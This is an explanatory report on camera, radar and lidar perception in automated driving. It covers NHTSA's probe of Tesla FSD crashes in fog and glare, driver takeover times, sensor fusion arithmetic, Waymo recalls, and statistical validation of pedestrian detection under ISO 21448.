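Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA says its concerns extend to the updated system. In March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

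Nine crashes is a small number for more than three million cars, but the crash rate is unknown because there is no figure for the miles driven on FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes.

The time window also affects which crashes are counted. The investigation now counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. In questions to the regulator about Tesla's public safety statistics, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) refers to a five-second window. If a driver took over from FSD six seconds before a crash, the crash would count under the 15-second window but not under the five-second one.

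### What a one-second warning gives a driver

The regulator does not specify how long "immediately before" is. If it is one second, for example, a car at 110 km/h travels 31 metres in that time. Once the driver has pressed the brake, the car needs another 78 metres to stop, assuming it slows at 6 m/s².

Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control from an automated system. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Average times in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at about 113 km/h when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those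 who had been reading.

The table shows how fast a car travelling at 110 km/h would hit a stationary obstacle, assuming it keeps its speed until the driver takes over and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Warning before impact | Takeover in 0.7 seconds | Takeover in 2.7 seconds | Takeover in 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 103 km/h | 110 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 77 km/h | 110 km/h | 110 km/h |
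| 3 seconds | 34 km/h | 103 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 4 seconds | Stops in time | 77 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time | 34 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 6 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time | 110 km/h |

With a one-second warning, a driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond hits the obstacle before braking. Even the fastest driver in the table barely slows the car. Steering can sometimes avoid a crash in less distance than braking, but it is risky when the driver does not know what is in the next lane. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, the average driver still needs about 3.4 seconds of warning.

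These times do not apply directly to FSD. Many of the experiments allowed people to look away from the road, which Tesla forbids, and an attentive driver may brake before any warning. But participants in a simulator often expect to take over at some point, while someone who has used FSD for months without trouble may not.

Zhang and colleagues found that people took over driving sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request at all. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers can learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

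### Tesla's position

Tesla's main argument is that the driver is responsible for watching the road at all times. In an April 2024 briefing recorded by NHTSA, the company pointed to its owner's manual, on-screen messages and a video, which tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in full control. Topka (2025), the head of the regulator's defects office, notes in an email that the manuals also require hands on the wheel. The supervision these instructions require is meant to cover situations such as the sun blinding a camera, when a driver who lowers the sun visor may well see a truck that the camera no longer detects.

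The regulator is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions, or that they had to intervene. A driver can see fog but can't tell how much of the road the software can still detect. If the car keeps its speed and the screen shows nothing unusual, the driver has some reason to think the cameras are working well enough.

Tesla's publicity also weakens its argument about the driver's responsibility. The company wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When another post said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". The whiteout claim could be literally true and still misleading, because a car that gets through one whiteout may not be reliable in the next. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these and 13 other public examples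 are accurate, and whether they imply more capability than the system has.

Tesla also says it has improved the technology. Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024) lists better camera cleaning among the changes in FSD version 13.2.1. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that, according to Tesla, version 15 should choose more appropriate speeds in bad weather. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but it gives no starting figure and does not separate fog or glare from other conditions. Tesla's *Article 39* describes tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with results divided by weather and time of day. Such tests are more relevant to this question than an overall crash rate if they include enough dense fog and low sun.

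On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon counting", which it presented as a breakthrough, stops glare from degrading its cameras' performance. The term seems to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw measurements instead of a picture that software has already processed for viewing.

Raw measurements can help in some kinds of glare. Suppose raw values range from 0 to 4,095, and glare raises the road's value to 3,000 and a dark car's to 2,900. If the processing turns everything above 2,800 white, the car disappears from the picture but remains in the raw data. If stronger glare pushes both values to 4,095, the car is missing from the raw data too. Raw data also can't restore light that fog scatters away before it reaches the lens. The technique could therefore reduce the effects of glare considerably, but the claim that it "eliminates" them is hard to accept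 without test results.

### The July 2026 request and Tesla's answers

In its letter of 2 July, the regulator asks Tesla for those test results and for the hardware and software versions that use photon counting. For each crash, Tesla must assess whether the technique would have improved detection and the car's response. The regulator also asks whether Tesla changed its warning thresholds because of photon counting, since a company that trusts its cameras more in glare might set the warning to appear later.

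NHTSA also requested the emails, meeting notes, test records and data related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. The contents are not public, so this is a guess based mainly on the title. The document could instead record one engineer's opinion or a proposal that later tests contradicted. The same article quotes Musk's view that cameras alone are safer than cameras combined with the ordinary radar that Tesla once used.

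The letter's most useful request for judging the cameras may be for the greatest distances at which the system can detect an object and classify it, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would make it possible to calculate a safe speed. Suppose the system can detect a stopped car in fog from 60 metres. If the software starts braking after half a second at 6 m/s², the car can stop in time from about 86 km/h. If it instead alerts a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over, the safe speed is only about 55 km/h.

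Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The answer on detection distances was still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

Tesla's answers to the regulator, NHTSA, may never become public in full. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response permanently confidential. It argued that competitors could use the details to improve their own vehicles and investigative methods, and that hostile parties could use them to smear the brand. A later response had no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential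 Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). NHTSA can still use confidential answers when deciding whether to seek a recall, but outside researchers cannot check them.

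## Do radar and lidar make up for what cameras miss?

Radar and lidar can detect many objects that cameras miss in glare or darkness, because they do not depend on light from the scene. How much this improves safety depends on how the software combines the sensors and how often they fail at the same time. Extra sensors help much less when the car detects an obstacle but misjudges it, and such errors account for most of Waymo's recalls.

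### A backlit pedestrian, a stationary truck and a flooded road

Low sun behind a pedestrian affects lidar much less than a camera, because lidar filters out most light except the reflections of its own pulses. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, neighbouring points are about 14 centimetres apart at 78 metres, the stopping distance from 100 km/h. A 1.7-metre adult at that distance reflects about 12 rows of three or four points. This is coarser than a camera image, but lidar measures the distance to every point, which separates the pedestrian from the background. Very dark clothing returns fewer points, and fog or dust scatters the pulses much as it scatters visible light.

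Car radars use radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog and most dust. Radar measures closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency, but someone walking across the car's path has nearly the same closing speed as the posts beside the road. A person also returns a much weaker echo than a car.

Older radars can struggle to distinguish a stationary truck from a bridge or road sign, even though the truck returns a strong echo. All three approach a moving car at the same speed, so the radar has to separate them by angle. If it can only separate objects at least 4 degrees apart, objects 100 metres away merge when they are less than about 7 metres apart. A car that braked for every stationary echo would stop for bridges, so driver-assistance software has often ignored these echoes unless a camera confirmed them. Newer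 imaging radars measure angles much more finely. In clear air, lidar can trace the side of a trailer even when it is the same colour as the sky.

On a flooded road, still water reflects most of the laser and radio signal away from the car, like a mirror. The resulting gap in the data is a clue that there is water, but wet tarmac can cause the same gap. A camera may pick up ripples or reflections. None of the three sensors measures the water's depth, so the car has to estimate it, for example from a map of the road's height.

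### Combining the sensors

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the lists of objects they produce. In early fusion, software combines the measurements first, and one network detects objects in the combined data. Waymo's design is in between. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, whose output feeds into a single view of the scene, as co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026).

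Suppose a pedestrian in mist produces a faint edge in the image and five lidar points. If neither detector reaches its confidence threshold, late fusion has nothing to merge, whereas early fusion can use the fact that the edge and the points are in the same place. But early fusion requires the sensors to be precisely aligned. An error of one degree in the camera's angle shifts the pedestrian's apparent position by 1.4 metres at 78 metres. Late fusion is easier to inspect and keeps working if one sensor fails. A network trained on combined data may come to depend on one sensor, so developers sometimes blank out sensors at random during training.

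Small disagreements are easy to resolve. If a camera puts a truck at 53 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and radar puts it at 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, software can weight each figure by 1/error²:

(53/9 + 50/1) / (1/9 + 1/1) = 50.3 metres.

The typical error of the result is 0.95 metres, slightly better than radar alone.

It is harder when radar reports an obstacle and the camera reports nothing, because there is nothing to average. Suppose an obstacle is present in one check out of 10,000. Radar returns an echo from 99% of obstacles, but also gives a false one in 1% of the other checks. In clear air the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, and in dense fog it misses 60%. If the errors are independent, the odds of a real obstacle are

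1/10,000 × 99%/1% × the camera's miss rate.

That is about one in 100,000 in clear air and one in 170 in fog. With the braking threshold of one in 1,000 used earlier, the car should ignore the echo in clear air and brake for it in fog. The software therefore needs an accurate estimate of how well the cameras are working to weigh the sensors correctly. A car that is poor at detecting camera degradation could make the wrong choice even with a good radar.

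### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose a camera misses one object in 1,000 and radar misses one in 100. If the car responds when either detects something, and their failures are independent, it misses one object in 100,000. But some causes affect both sensors. A parked van can hide a child from both, for example, and an electrical fault can disable both. If *s* is the share of camera misses whose cause also defeats the radar, the joint miss rate is

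0.001 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01].

When *s* is a tenth, the result is 0.000109, or about one in 9,200. The next table compares this with the results for other values of *s* and for a radar that is ten times as good.

| Share of camera misses with a shared cause | Radar misses 1 in 100 | Radar misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
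| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

When a tenth of camera misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, a better radar barely helps. Finding and removing these shared causes is more useful. They are hard to count because an object that every sensor misses may not appear in the car's own records.

A rule that requires both sensors to agree, like the one Tesla used for unclassified objects at the time of the Williston crash, makes the car miss more objects. With the miss rates above, it would miss about 1.1% of objects, 11 times as many as with the camera alone. Responding to either sensor avoids these extra misses, but the car then has roughly as many false alarms as the two sensors combined.

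### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Sensor fusion was the standard approach when Tesla challenged it. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller traces the success of sensor fusion to the 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The winning car, Stanley, combined five laser scanners with a camera and two radars. At a Tesla event in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, pointed out that the audience had driven there using their eyes and brains, without lasers. He argued that roads are designed for vision and that lidar is a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress".

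The argument was also about cost and scale. According to Miller, a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers in 2019, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Tesla had collected more than a billion miles of data from cars using Autopilot, while Waymo had collected about 10 million.

Tesla's cars still had a forward radar at that time. Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021) reports that in April 2021 Musk called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to remove. Tesla removed it from North American Model 3 and Model Y cars delivered starting in May 2021, and from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to Motor Authority. Cars for other markets kept it at first.

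NHTSA then stopped listing four safety features for the changed cars, including emergency braking. In response, Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status and IIHS planned to withdraw its top award (Fortune, 2021). Neither decision followed a test in which the camera-only cars had done worse. Tesla later said that the Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active safety without radar (Thubron, *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*). Comparing the same models with and without radar is sensible, but software differences could also have affected the result.

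Musk's main safety argument against radar and lidar is what he calls sensor contention. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, and that lidar works poorly in snow, rain and dust. Disagreement is a real problem for a car that combines its sensors badly, but software can weigh each sensor by its reliability in the conditions, as the fog example shows. The article also publishes messages from May 2021 in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but added that no such radar existed. So he was objecting partly to the quality of available radar, which has since improved.

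According to New India Abroad, Elluswamy said in January 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras already capture enough information. He may be right about a sofa in daylight, which a better network could recognise from the same pixels. But if fog or glare has removed all trace of an object from the image, no network can recover it. A camera-only car then has to slow down or stop, as a careful human driver would.

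### The case for several kinds of sensor

Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, and thinks cameras are reasonable for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he argues that a driverless car has to be much safer than a person, and that weak sensors lead to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He says each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort. Early progress with cameras would therefore be a poor guide to how reliable they can become.

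His examples include a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera image showed almost nothing, but lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another, a branch got caught on a Waymo and the wipers couldn't remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. The extra sensors can therefore supply information that cameras miss. But Waymo chose these examples, and they don't show how often a camera-only car would have crashed instead of slowing down.

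The two Florida trailer crashes that Miller cites against relying on cameras are weak evidence, because both Teslas also had radar. Miller is also wrong that the NTSB established in both cases that the cameras had failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, because the second crash happened before morning twilight.

Other American companies are closer to Waymo's position than to Tesla's. Rivian uses lidar and radar, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said lidar works "where the camera will be completely blinded" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). Waymo (2026) reports that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years and is increasingly common in consumer cars.

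Baidu's driverless taxis in China combine several kinds of sensor. DSHR's Blog (2026), a commentator's site, states that lidar is standard on most Chinese electric cars, but gives no count. In Europe, Mercedes-Benz's CLA uses cameras and radar but no lidar. Tesla is using its own safety studies to support exemptions from European rules for its camera-only system. One of these exemptions mainly concerns manoeuvres that the car starts itself and fewer prompts to hold the wheel, not the choice of sensors. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests of how the car handled features such as roundabouts and crossings, with no safety-critical events.

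### What do comparative tests show?

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV published tests of driver assistance in 36 cars. The highway scenarios included a boar running across the road and, at night, an unlit car stopped across two lanes (Electrek, 2025). Each car had one attempt at a scenario, according to iChongqing. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs and 103 of 233 city runs. In one city test, 11 cars hit a child dummy.

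According to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*, the camera-only Teslas passed five of six highway scenarios, and no rival passed more than three. This is good evidence that adding lidar does not guarantee better driving. It is weaker evidence about the sensors themselves, because the cars also differed in software, computers and brakes. Small differences in the scores could also be due to chance. If two cars each had a two-in-three chance of passing each of six scenarios, one would beat the other by at least two passes about 36% of the time. In the city tests, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and the Model 3 only five, although both rely on cameras. The scenarios did not specifically test fog or low sun, where lidar or radar should help most.

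In his 2025 video *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober compared a Tesla Model Y with a Lexus carrying a Luminar lidar. The Tesla stopped for a child dummy in clear conditions and in front of bright lights, but hit it in thick artificial fog and heavy water spray. The Tesla also drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead, while the lidar car stopped every time.

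Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of the newer FSD software, and footage appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the car hit the wall. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, later repeated the wall test with FSD. An older Model Y did not stop for the wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped. Rober's result therefore does not apply to every Tesla, and a few staged tests cannot establish a failure rate.

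The painted wall was the most famous part of the video, but it shows the least about the limits of cameras, because the camera images contained enough information to reveal it, even if the software did not use it. When a car approaches from 50 to 40 metres, everything painted on the wall grows by 25% in the image, whereas a real tree 200 metres away would grow by only 5%. Thick fog and spray can prevent such information from reaching the camera, and drivers are far more likely to encounter them than a painted wall.

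Recorded data allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can give networks the same scenes and change only the sensors. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used nuScenes, a collection of street recordings. Average precision for locating objects in three dimensions was 35.6% with cameras, 64.7% with lidar and 68.5% with both. This measure penalises errors in position, the main weakness of cameras. Later camera networks that use longer video have narrowed the gap. The measure also covers only detection, not how the whole car performs. In Kidd and Spivey's track tests, the camera-only Subaru did far better than the two cars with radar.

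### Errors that more sensors do not prevent

Waymo's recalls show how a car with cameras, radar and lidar can still fail. The explanations in the table are from Waymo, which writes its own recall reports.

| Filed | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck | Wrong prediction of the truck's movement |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Pole given a low "damage score"; no hard road edge on the map |
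| May 2025 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Problems with detecting the barriers or responding to them |
| December 2025 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Software judged that the car was in the way |
| May 2026 | A car drove on at a flooded road | Software detected the water and slowed but did not stop |
| July 2026 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Zones not recognised, or other hazards given priority |
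| November 2026 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Closed lanes not properly recognised or avoided |
| November 2026 | A collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic | Officer temporarily hidden |

In the first recall, a tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the mismatch in orientation between the two trucks led the software to predict the pickup's path wrongly. A second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistakes, just as sensors can fail for the same reason.

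The utility pole case involved perception, but the car may have detected the pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system gave the pole a low damage score, apparently an estimate that hitting it would do little harm. Poor sensing could have contributed more to the collisions with chains, since a chain 2 centimetres thick can fall between lidar beams. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) does not specify how many of the 16 collisions came from poor detection and how many from the car's response.

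The cause of the school-bus error is clearer. The cars stopped or were stopping for the bus, then drove on because their software determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a change in how the software predicted what others would do, and states that the sensors remained fully functional. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles in November 2025, but the NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin in January 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA began in November to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after the update.

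The flooded road had a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The failure was in the system's response to what it had detected. As a temporary fix, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive if such flooding is likely.

Stopping cars from entering closed lanes has been harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven that drove between cones near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo updated the software in June, but eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three more did so on 9 November, days after another update. California then banned the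 cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

Musk claimed in 2025 that Waymos could not drive on highways because of sensor contention. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November, and the explanations for the later incidents do not mention disagreement between sensors. Lidar can measure the position of every cone in a row, but the software may still not recognize that the row closes a lane. These recalls do not show that Waymo makes such mistakes more often than Tesla, because errors that a supervising driver corrects rarely enter public records.

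The Waymo in the collision at the junction had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An obstacle that hides a person from a camera will usually also hide them from a lidar in the same position. While the officer is hidden, the car has to remember their last instruction and determine whether it still applies.

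## How is perception tested before a system is put on the road?

Developers test a perception system by stating where and when the car will drive, working out what could go wrong there, and measuring how often it does. For example, the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian backlit by low sun even when every part works as its engineers intended. Developers start with recorded and simulated scenes, then move on to test tracks and public roads.

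### Danger from a system that works as designed

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a faulty memory chip that corrupts the camera image. It does not cover a working camera and network that fail to pick out a person against the sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such failures. It aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or weaknesses in its performance. Its scope includes misuse that a maker could foresee but excludes hacking and deliberate abuse.

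A triggering condition is a feature of a scene that makes a correctly built system behave dangerously, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in even daylight, whom the car reliably detects | A pedestrian against low sun, whom the car has missed in tests |
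| Unknown | An odd scene that nobody thought of, but which the car handles | A skateboarder whom the software ignores, before anyone has noticed the problem |

*PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, recounts the standard's example of a skateboarder whom the software ignores because they move faster than the pedestrians in its training data. Once a test reveals the problem, engineers can retrain the network. They can also restrict the system, for instance by making the car drive more slowly towards a low sun or hand control to a driver.

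Engineers can work through a list of known dangers, but they have to search for unknown ones and estimate how often cars will meet those that remain. A developer therefore has to show that the car behaves safely in known situations and that other unsafe situations are sufficiently unlikely, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* by ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing.

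A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for machine learning. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by errors in the output of AI components. *PCICF* notes that the guidance also covers training and test data, which should include people of different sizes, ages and poses.

### From operating conditions to a requirement

According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), developers usually define the operational design domain first, then identify triggering conditions, and then turn those into concrete test scenarios. For example, if a company wants its car to drive in a city at up to 60 km/h in dry weather, the domain includes low sun unless the company excludes the hour after sunrise and the hour before sunset.

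The main hazard is that the car brakes too late for a pedestrian, and another is that it brakes for nothing. The triggering conditions for late braking might include sun just above the road ahead, a dirty windscreen, dark clothes, a small pedestrian and a parked car that hides the pedestrian's legs. Engineers also have to consider combinations of these, because dirt that hardly matters at noon can scatter low sunlight into a haze across the whole image.

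At 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second), the car needs 31.5 metres to stop, given the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier examples. The company adds 2 metres so that the car stops short of the pedestrian, and another 2 because the camera sits that far behind the front bumper. The system must therefore detect the pedestrian when they are about 36 metres from the camera. At a constant speed, the car would reach them two seconds later. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so the requirement has to include people who are still on the pavement.

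The company then has to define a miss. Counting missed encounters is better than counting missed frames. Suppose two detectors are tested in 100 encounters of 50 frames each, and both miss 10% of the frames. One misses five scattered frames in every encounter, which tracking can bridge, while the other misses all 50 frames in ten encounters, which puts ten pedestrians in danger. An encounter should count as missed if the system has no confirmed detection by the time the pedestrian is 36 metres away, or if it loses the pedestrian again before the car has stopped. Pedestrians who first come into view at less than 36 metres need a separate test, since no detector could meet this requirement for them.

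ISO 21448 calls the level of risk that a developer will accept the acceptance criterion. The validation target is the test result that would show the system meets it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain an example from the standard, in which an emergency braking system may not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. They also describe how to split a dangerous event into two parts that engineers can measure separately. For the backlit pedestrian, this gives

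late detections per kilometre = encounters per kilometre × miss rate.

Suppose the company accepts one late detection per million kilometres, and a car meets a backlit pedestrian entering its path once every 10,000 kilometres. The car would meet 100 such pedestrians per million kilometres, so its miss rate could be at most 1%. These invented figures are lenient, because a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year could still have up to 1,500 late detections a year. Not all of these would lead to a collision, since some pedestrians would step back in time.

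### How many encounters does the test need?

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

So 299 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1%. Without splitting the problem in two, the company would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a late detection. But splitting it means the company also has to know how often cars meet backlit pedestrians. If it estimates that frequency with 95% confidence too, the guaranteed confidence in both results together is only 90%.

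A good system can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Allowing one miss raises the required number of encounters to 473, but a system with a miss rate of 0.1% then passes 92% of the time. The company has to choose the number of encounters and allowed misses in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a test after a miss raises the chance that a bad system passes.

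The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the company makes 13 runs at each of 23 crossings, which also comes to 299. Runs at the same crossing share a background, a road surface and perhaps a dummy, so their results tend to agree. A common approximation for the effective number of encounters is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*],

where *m* is the number of runs per crossing and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *r* = 0.5, the 299 runs are worth about 43 independent ones. Even without a single miss, they would support only a miss rate below about 7%.

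A test result for low sun does not carry over to fog or darkness. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detection, notes that none of the earlier work it reviews examines whether a system that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another.

### Test data, and what an average can hide

To build the test set, the company can search recordings from its own cars for every stretch where the car drove towards a low sun, using the time, the place and the car's heading to calculate the sun's position. This is better than searching for pedestrians that the current detector found, which would leave out the ones it missed. People can then label the pedestrians using later frames, where they are closer and easier to see. Training and test recordings should come from different streets and days, because neighbouring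 frames are nearly identical.

Developers often sum up a detector's performance in one number, its average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Groups that are rare in the test data barely affect this number. If 3% of the labelled pedestrians are children, a detector that is perfect for adults and never detects a child still scores about 97%.

Real detectors have shown a milder form of this weakness. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. Of the 20,115 pedestrians labelled by age, only 591 were children. The next table gives results for three of the detectors and the average of all eight. The last column is calculated from the number of labels in each group.

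| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Everyone missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 13.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 24.3% |

Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, a difference that its overall miss rate of 5.9% does not show. At night, the eight detectors missed an average of 63% of children and 38% of adults, although the night images contain only about 70 children. Average differences in miss rate by gender and skin tone were small, at 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points, but at night the miss rate was 3.4 points higher for women than for men.

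Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels, which would explain the gap but not make it less dangerous. The study included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall in the image. With the same camera, a 1.2-metre child must be about 30% closer than a 1.7-metre adult to reach that height. A benchmark with this cut-off would also leave out the backlit pedestrian, whether adult or child. At 36 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult is 47 pixels tall and a child 33. The study counted misses in single images, so its rates do not show how often a car would fail to detect a child during a whole approach.

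Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) later tested eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. The detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or appeared from the side. The side view matters most because people crossing the road usually appear that way. Hiding the legs, the first part of the body a parked car blocks from view, also raised the miss rate more than hiding the head or upper body. For Cascade R-CNN, the best detector, a hidden right knee added 9.6 percentage points to the miss rate, and a hidden wrist added about 5.

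In the same study, the share of pedestrians missed depended heavily on the confidence threshold. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians when every detection counted, and 10.8% with a threshold of 0.75. For a detector called ALFNet, the figures were 7% and 61%. A test result is therefore of little use unless the engineers used the threshold the car will use.

The company should report results for backlit adults and children separately, with 299 encounters for each group. If it mixed the two groups in the same proportions as the street images, 299 encounters would include about nine children. A detector that missed a quarter of all children would still detect all nine about 8% of the time.

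### Weighting misses by the harm they could do

A slightly late detection is much less dangerous than none, but counting encounters treats every miss alike. The table shows how fast the car would hit the pedestrian, again starting from 60 km/h with the same delay and braking. The last column gives the impact energy, which depends on the square of the speed, as a share of the energy at full speed.

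| Distance from the bumper at first detection | Impact speed | Share of full impact energy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 m or more | Stops in time | 0% |
| 30 m | 15 km/h | 6% |
| 25 m | 32 km/h | 28% |
| 20 m | 42 km/h | 50% |
| Never detected | 60 km/h | 100% |

Suppose one version of the software detects ten pedestrians late, at 30 metres, and a second version misses two pedestrians entirely. The second version has fewer errors, but when they are weighted by energy, its two misses add up to 2 and the ten late detections to 0.6, which makes it about three times as bad. The choice of weights is a judgement, because injuries do not rise exactly with energy, and a child or an old person may die in a collision that a young adult survives. A developer should therefore publish the plain counts alongside the weighted result.

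*When and How Severely* (2026) applies the same idea to driving models that receive noisy images. It sorts their errors into six bands of severity, so two disturbances that cause the same average error in the car's path can get different safety ratings if one causes severe errors more often. The paper also sets a separate noise limit for each of six driving scenarios, because a single limit was stricter than necessary in four of them. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's release criteria, which likewise divide predicted collisions by severity and include a separate review of encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

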